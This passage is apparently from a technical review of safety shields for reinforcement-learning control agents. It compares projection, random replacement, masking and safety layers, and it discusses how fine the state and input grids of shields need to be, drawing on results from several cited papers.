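
They had to devise a mask for the continuous agents because they knew of no existing one. It rescales the full range of each input, from u_min to u_max, to an allowed range from a to b:

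ũ = a + (u − u_min)(b − a)/(u_max − u_min)

The method requires the full set of actions and the allowed set to be boxes with the same centre and sides parallel to the input axes. This condition can exclude many safe actions. In the scalar example, the full range is centred at zero, so at x = 0.1 the mask could allow only −0.7 to 0.7 and would exclude the safe inputs from −1.0 to −0.7. At x = 0.5, it could allow only −0.1 to 0.1. Above x = 0.57, zero is unsafe, so no allowed range exists. The later masks from Stolz and colleagues do not need a common centre.

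All three methods prevented every safety violation on both tasks. The differences between them were clearer on the quadrotor task. The following table gives the trained agents' rewards on that task with the naive tuple, followed by the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Rewards closer to zero are better. The published rewards are negative even though the stated reward formula is always positive, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

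| Agent | Actions | Projection | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) |
| PPO | discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| TD3 | continuous | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| SAC | continuous | −0.20 (52%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | discrete | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |

Four of the five agents earned more reward with random replacement than with projection, and the average intervention rate was 8%, compared with 37% for projection. However, the difference in reward was much larger than the variation in the results only for SAC. Masking was the best method with TD3 (−0.16) and the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). A fallback controller did best with continuous PPO (−0.27) but was slightly worse than projection with TD3 and SAC.

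The choice of tuple mattered much more for PPO than for TD3, as the results for their continuous versions show:

| Tuple | PPO, projection | PPO, random replacement | TD3, projection | TD3, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Adaption penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Safe action | −0.44 (68%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.18 (7%) |
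| Both | −0.39 (57%) | −0.36 (41%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (6%) |

With the safe action tuple and random replacement, the shield still changed 86% of PPO's proposals after training. TD3, an off-policy method, did slightly better with that tuple than with the naive one. These results fit the theory that on-policy methods such as PPO should learn from their own proposals. Averaged over all five agents, the adaption penalty gave the highest training reward and the fewest interventions, even though it was a simple constant. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible and the safe action tuple only for off-policy methods.

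### Why random replacement may fail on a grid

Random replacement had several advantages over projection in this benchmark. It explored the inside of the safe set instead of repeatedly testing its edge, and it kept the system away from states with little room to manoeuvre. It also avoided the failures that sometimes occurred when small numerical errors left the projection's optimiser without a solution.

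These advantages shrink with a grid-based shield. A lookup always finds a permitted input, so the numerical problem disappears. With the five-input list, six of the ten cells in the scalar example permit only one input, so random replacement and projection execute the same action in those cells. In the other four, both rules choose between the same two inputs.

A more serious difference is that Krasowski and colleagues' shield passed safe continuous actions unchanged. If a grid-based shield replaced every off-grid proposal at random, a continuous policy would lose all influence over the system. In the cell [0.2, 0.4], the shield would pick −1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent proposed. The expected return would then be the same for every continuous policy, so neither a better critic nor more exploration could improve it. The nearest-input rule at least lets the agent choose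 between −1 and 0.

The benchmark's ranking is therefore a poor guide for a shield that executes only listed inputs. It is more relevant if the shield lets safe off-grid actions through, or if it rounds each proposed action first and uses random replacement only when the rounded input is forbidden.

The discrete agents provide indirect evidence about short action lists. DQN had the highest rewards in the table, and with random replacement, discrete PPO did much better than continuous PPO. But discrete PPO earned −0.11 without a shield and had no violations in those test episodes, so the discrete version may have been easier to learn. With projection, the two versions of PPO performed about equally. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a driving study by Wang (2022), in which a masked agent reached its goal less often than a continuous agent with projection. They suggest the masked agent's list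 of only three actions may have been too coarse.

### Training a drone with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from training with its safety filter active. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest change to a proposed input needed for the plan to end in a safe region. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight that went slightly beyond the permitted area. The agent controlled four continuous thrusts.

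In the full method, the filter corrected actions during training, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and episodes started only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. A grid-based shield would make the last part easy, because the software would only have to choose a starting state in a winning cell.

The table compares agents with and without this training. The highest possible return was 250, and a lower rate of input change means smoother control.

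| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing the filter | Rate of input change with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

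Training with the filter did not reduce the final return, which was 7% higher than with ordinary training but only 2% higher than that of the best agent trained with a penalty for violations. Standard deviations were around 14. The filter more clearly improved learning speed and safety during training. Ordinary training needed 2.5 times as many interactions to pass a return of 200 as the filtered agent with weight 1. Violations fell from 83% of training steps to 0.22%, and the rest occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter.

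With small penalties, the agent came to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed when the researchers removed the filter. A penalty weight of 10 prevented the collapse, but the agent still violated constraints without the filter. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a possible 375. An agent trained with only a penalty for violations reached 311.7.

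These results come from a continuous filter that did not change safe actions. The closest evidence for a grid-based shield is Brorholt and colleagues' car-following test, but the agent in that test proposed no off-grid actions that would need correcting.

### Learning through the safety layer

The designer can also build the projection into the policy as its last layer. The algorithm then differentiates through it, so that each update takes account of how the shield changes the action. If ũ is the projected action and θ stands for the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

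∇ũ = (∂ũ/∂u) ∇u

with both gradients taken with respect to θ. For a safe proposal, ∂ũ/∂u is 1 in one dimension and the update is the usual one. For an unsafe proposal, it is zero, because a small change in the proposal does not change the projected action. With several inputs, projection onto a flat boundary keeps the part of the gradient along the boundary and removes the part perpendicular to it.

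If the whole gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, projection removes all of it, and *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that training can then stay stuck indefinitely. The paper compares projection with a ray mask. In the scalar example at x = 0.1, the mask multiplies any change in the proposed action by 0.40 or 0.46, depending on the side of the centre. The derivative is therefore never zero, but the mask also alters safe actions.

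Markgraf and colleagues compared the safety layer with the simpler approach of treating the shield as part of the environment. They prove that both approaches have the same best return. For methods like A2C, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values, even the updates are identical. The approaches differ for methods with deterministic policies, such as TD3. When the shield is part of the environment, the agent has trouble only if its critic is accurate enough to be flat, whereas the safety layer always removes part of the gradient.

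Their TD3 experiments were consistent with this analysis. Without further changes, the safety layer did slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the quadrotor, energy-management and navigation tasks, where several training runs failed to converge. Adding a loss for the distance between the proposed and projected actions helped, though it pulls the policy back only as far as the boundary. Training a second critic to predict future penalties also helped, and it can move the policy further inside the boundary.

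With the better remedy for each task, the safety layer matched or outperformed the environment-based agent with a penalty. It needed 3 to 12 times as much computation. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, and the evidence covers only convex, continuous safe sets.

A table of single inputs would stop gradients from passing through a safety layer, even when the proposed action is safe. This is because the nearest-input rule has a derivative of zero between its jumps and no derivative at them. If the table stores ranges instead, the derivative is 1 for every proposal inside the range, and the agent can learn from its safe actions in the usual way.

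## Whether a finer input grid is worth its cost

Listing more inputs can recover lost states and actions. Halving the input step never makes the shield less permissive, but it adds a successor set for every new input in every cell.

### The price of extra inputs

The table has |X̂| × |Û| cell-input pairs, where X̂ is the set of cells and Û is the set of quantized inputs. With k values for each of m input dimensions, Û has kᵐ members.

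For Corsi and colleagues' robot, halving both input steps would increase the number of joint inputs 3.5 times, from 85 to 297 (nine speeds times 33 turning rates). On a grid of 8,400 cells, roughly the size of their coarsest, this would raise the number of cell-input pairs from 714,000 to 2.5 million. Halving all three cell widths instead would give eight times as many cells and 5.7 million pairs. Refining the inputs adds fewer pairs here because the robot has only two inputs but three state variables. For a machine with six inputs, going from five values each to nine would give 34 times as many joint inputs.

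For a fixed safety property, the designer does most of this computation only once. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the robot's coarsest abstraction would take nearly eight minutes to build instead of just over two. A shield that updates its table at run time would have to process the extra inputs at every update.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) gives a much larger running-time bound of |X̂|² × |Û|! for a probabilistic shield. Its algorithm removes actions that are too risky and restarts the calculation after each change. The factorial is probably far too pessimistic, because each restart removes at least one action from at least one cell, so there are at most |X̂| × (|Û| − 1) restarts.

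Certifying ranges of inputs often recovers actions with less computation than refining the grid. In the scalar example, widening one permitted input requires computing about 20 successor sets per cell, while going from five inputs to 33 requires 28 and still leaves gaps. For the robot, widening one joint input into a box requires about 40, compared with 212 for the finer list. However, a box can miss safe combinations of coupled inputs that a longer list might include.

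### The precision inequality

How fine does each grid need to be? Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, answer this for a class of stable systems. They call a finite model ε-approximately bisimilar to the real system if paired states lie within ε of each other and either system can match any move of the other without breaking this limit. For a system whose input stays constant during each time step of length τ, they prove that this holds if

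β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε

The function β bounds how far apart two trajectories can be after one step if they start ε apart and receive the same input. The function γ (not the discount factor here) bounds the extra distance when the inputs differ by μ. The last term is the error from rounding the next state to a grid point. The proof adds the three terms and checks that the new states are still within ε of each other.

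When the finite model and the real system can each match the other's moves, if the model has no suitable controller, the real system has none either, up to the chosen precision. An ordinary safety game does not give the designer this information. But the matching move may use a different input, so the theorem does not justify passing an off-grid action through the shield unchanged.

The inequality requires trajectories under the same input to converge. In the scalar example, two states ε apart end up 1.5ε apart, so no choice of grids satisfies the inequality. Pola and colleagues give a similar counterexample, ẋ = x, for which no countable model achieves any finite precision. A safety game can still work on such systems because it only requires some input that keeps the state in the region. The budget condition for the scalar example also has separate terms for the cell width and the input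 step.

### Why refining one grid alone stops paying

Pola and colleagues apply the theorem to a damped pendulum with torque between −1.5 and 1.5. The condition becomes

6.17e^(−2.08τ) ε + √(3.96μ) + η/2 ≤ ε

For a precision of 0.25, they choose τ = 2, η = 0.4 and μ = 0.00015. This gives the model 25 states but 20,001 inputs. The following table shows the best precision the inequality guarantees when only one grid changes.

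| Change | States | Inputs | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20,001 | 0.248 |
| Input step halved | 25 | 40,001 | 0.240 |
| Every torque available | 25 | unlimited | 0.221 |
| Cell width halved | 121 | 20,001 | 0.138 |
| No rounding of states | unlimited | 20,001 | 0.027 |

Even an infinitely fine input grid would improve the precision by only about a tenth, because most of the error comes from rounding the state. Refining the state grid helps much more, though error from rounding the input eventually limits that improvement. Extra computation helps most when it refines the grid that contributes more error relative to the computation it requires.

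The grid has 20,001 inputs partly because the error bound is loose. The bound contains a square root, so halving the input term requires a step a quarter of the size. The pendulum is heavily damped, and a direct calculation shows that a torque error of δ changes its angle and velocity by at most δ while the angle stays within one radian. With this bound, a step of 0.025 gives the same precision with 121 inputs. The control strategy that Pola and colleagues found uses four torques: −1.5, −0.71, 1.38 and 1.5.

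*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) refines the state grid from 20 × 14 cells to 280 × 60 while keeping ten inputs. On the finer grid, the safety controller covers almost the largest possible region. The paper also computes an optimistic abstraction whose region contains the true one, so the gap between the optimistic region and the controller's region bounds how many states further refinement could recover. The result may depend on monotonicity, since a single extreme input can sometimes decide whether a cell in a monotone system is winning. It also concerns only states, so it doesn't show how many safe actions are excluded by using only ten inputs.

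Removing input quantization can increase the need for a fine state grid. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) synthesised controllers for random systems from both a finite list and a continuous set of inputs. The continuous set took much more computation, mostly to solve optimisation problems, and needed a much finer state partition. With a finite list, the software can sometimes prove that one input is better than all the others, but a continuous set always contains a nearby input with nearly the same bounds on its probability of success. The remaining uncertainty therefore falls only when the bounds tighten.

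### Placing the same inputs better

A uniform grid can leave out the strongest inputs. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example is limited to inputs between −0.7 and 0.7. A grid with a spacing of 0.25 then contains −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the shield keeps only six of the ten cells. The cells at the edge need a correction of at least 0.65, so moving the outermost inputs to ±0.7 keeps all ten cells without adding inputs.

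Zero is also worth including in the list when the reward penalizes actions, as the analysis of bang-bang policies suggests. An even number of equally spaced values on a range symmetric about zero leaves it out.

The remaining inputs can be closer together where small corrections matter. Ren and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Logarithmic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, use levels of the form

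0, ±d, ±d/ρ, ±d/ρ², …, with ρ = (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

Outside a small zone around zero, the rounding error is at most a fraction δ of the value. With δ = 1/3, each level is twice the previous one.

Logarithmic spacing on the range [−2, 2] can give the nine inputs 0, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±1 and ±2. In the original scalar example, the shield keeps all ten cells with either these inputs or nine uniform inputs spaced 0.5 apart. In the cell [0, 0.2], it permits five of the logarithmic inputs but only three of the uniform ones. In [0.8, 1.0], it permits two logarithmic inputs and three uniform ones. Without a disturbance, the logarithmic inputs can hold the state within 0.125 of the target 0.1, as closely as 17 inputs spaced 0.25 apart. The larger gaps near ±2 do no harm here because the agent needs strong inputs only to return from the edge.

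Ren and Dimarogonas apply their quantizer to states. For inputs, they keep one at each grid point for each region the next state can reach. This avoids listing inputs with nearly the same effect, but it requires computing reachable sets first. They prove a feedback refinement relation between the real system and the abstraction, so a safety controller found on the abstraction also works on the real system. An approximate bisimulation is not available because the rounding error grows with the size of the state.

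Their experiment is weak evidence that logarithmic spacing saves computation. They repeat Pola and colleagues' pendulum task, and the pendulum takes 11.8 seconds to complete its movement instead of 24. They present this as a reduction in computation time. Both models have 25 states, but their controller has a wider torque range, from −2.5 to 2.5, and can change the torque every 0.2 seconds instead of every two.

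### Quantizers that zoom

A zoom quantizer changes its resolution as the system moves. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Ren and Dimarogonas, 2020) covers the state's path with a series of bounded regions. When the state approaches the edge of one region, the software creates the next. It makes the grid finer if the current region touches an obstacle or a target and may make it coarser otherwise. For systems whose trajectories converge, the paper proves approximate bisimulation if a version of the precision inequality holds in every region. The coarsest region therefore limits the overall precision, even if the grid is finer near obstacles.

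In the paper's example, a vehicle patrols between two areas while avoiding obstacles. The method uses 103 regions with 80 states each, or 8,240 states in total, compared with 91,035 in earlier work. Both zoom factors equal 1, so the resolution never changes, and the reduction comes from covering only the regions along a planned path. A shield could not reduce the count as much because it would need to cover everywhere the agent might go. The theorem also does not apply to this vehicle, because its trajectories do not converge. Two vehicles that start a metre apart with the same heading and inputs stay a metre apart.

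### Bounds on what a finer grid could earn

Precision in the state does not directly tell the designer how much reward a finer grid would add. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning*, address this with two Q-tables. Their abstraction divides both states and inputs into intervals, and each pair (s, a) can lead to several cells s′. The lower table assumes the worst reward and successor, and the upper table assumes the best:

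Q_low(s, a) = r_min(s, a) + γ min over s′ of max over a′ of Q_low(s′, a′)
Q_up(s, a) = r_max(s, a) + γ max over s′ of max over a′ of Q_up(s′, a′)

Here γ is again the discount factor. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that the true value lies between the two tables. The gap between the two tables' best entries for a cell therefore limits how much return any finer grid could add there.

They also state that after k updates the gap is at most

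L_x(k) η + L_u(k) μ

where the two constants depend on how sharply the dynamics and the reward can change. The separate terms again mean that refining only one grid leaves the other's contribution. The constants can also grow during learning. In the simplest case, each update multiplies the state constant by the discount factor and the system's growth factor, then adds a fixed amount. With a discount of 0.9 and the scalar system's factor of 1.5, the multiplier is 1.35, so the bound grows without limit.

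The published proof of this bound wrongly assumes that some constant times the distance between any two distinct states always exceeds the difference between their inputs. No such constant exists, because two states can be arbitrarily close together while their inputs differ by a fixed amount. The proof does not need this assumption if every state has the same set of inputs, although the constants change.

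The main test is the mountain car, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. The table gives the largest gap between the two Q-tables with a discount factor of 0.5.

| Input intervals | 40 intervals per state variable | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.98 | 1.18 | 0.86 |

Quadrupling the number of inputs barely changes the gap on the coarsest state grid but reduces it by about a third on the finest. This fits the argument for refining both grids, but the pattern is irregular. With 80 intervals, going from three inputs to six widens the gap from 1.11 to 1.83.

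Eight of the nine published gaps between the two tables are also larger than the stated settings allow for converged tables. Both tables use the same immediate reward here, and later values must lie between −2 and 0, so after discounting they can differ by at most 1. The tables had probably not converged, or the settings differed from those stated. Either way, the results are poor evidence of how much each grid contributes.

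Policies from both tables reached the top of the hill in a run with 160 intervals per state variable. With three inputs, the two policies also agreed in more cells as the state grid became finer. The other test used a Van der Pol oscillator, a system that swings back and forth without settling. The learned controller brought it close to the origin using −1, 0 and 1, but these were the only inputs available from the start, so the test doesn't measure the effect of quantizing a continuous actuator. Neither test included a safety shield.

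### Measuring what the shield allows

A fair comparison of input grids needs five measures, because a finer list can improve one without changing another.

- **Size of the winning region:** the volume of S\* divided by the volume of the largest region in which the real system can stay safe forever. If that region is unknown, the region from the finest grid can serve as a reference.
- **Permitted share of the safe action set:** the fraction of the continuous safe actions at a state that the shield passes unchanged.
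- **Override rate:** the fraction of proposals that the shield changes, with safe and unsafe proposals counted separately.
- **Override distance:** the average difference between the proposed and executed inputs, with each input divided by its range.
- **Return:** the total reward, measured both for a fixed controller and for an agent trained with the shield.

The second measure, the permitted share, is zero for five inputs and for 5,000, because any finite list covers zero length of a continuous interval. Adimoolam met a similar problem when he measured completeness by how much an abstraction trims from the edge of the input set. Trimming a finite set by any amount leaves nothing, so he defined the measure on a continuous set and then restricted the inputs to a list.

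The average distance from a safe action to the nearest permitted input is more informative. The table gives this distance at x = 0.1 in the scalar example, where the safe inputs run from −1.0 to 0.7. The shield keeps all ten cells in every row.

| Inputs | Number listed | Number permitted | Permitted share | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 0.44 |
| Step 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0.16 |
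| 0, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±1, ±2 | 9 | 5 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Step 0.25 | 17 | 6 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Certified range | – | −0.85 to 0.55 | 82% | 0.01 |

The first four inputs added bring most of the improvement. The distance that remains with a certified range comes entirely from the state grid.

*Safety through Permissibility* (2024) names two requirements for a shield, guaranteed correctness and minimal interference. The override rate measures interference directly, but for a continuous agent it stays near 100% with any list of single inputs. The override distance falls as the list gets finer.

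Return has to be measured separately from permissiveness because some safe actions are useless for the task. *Safety through Permissibility* calls an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best expected return. Excluding such actions does not reduce return in the long run, so allowing many more safe actions may not increase reward.

### An experiment that varies only the input grid

To isolate the effect of the input grid, an experiment would keep the dynamics, disturbance, safe set and state grid fixed. It would build shields from nested lists of input values, such as 5, 9, 17 and 33 values per input, and test each shield with the same continuous agent and replacement rule.

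The agent should first run with a frozen policy, to show the direct effect of the overrides, and then train separately behind each shield with several random seeds. Every run should start in a cell that is winning under the shortest list. Otherwise, a difference in return could come from lost states as well as lost actions. A shield that stores certified ranges on the same state grid would show how much an unlimited list could gain. Training a discrete agent on each list would separate the effect of having few inputs from the effect of correcting continuous proposals.

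A short literature search found no published experiment with this design. Corsi and colleagues refined the state grid but used the same 85 inputs throughout. Seyde and colleagues varied the number of actions, and Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud varied both the state and input grids, but neither study used a shield. The closest comparison is the 2020 work on random systems, which used finite and continuous inputs for the same task. But it refined the state partition differently in the two cases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the input grid, and it computed its controllers from a known model, so it doesn't show the effect on a learning agent.
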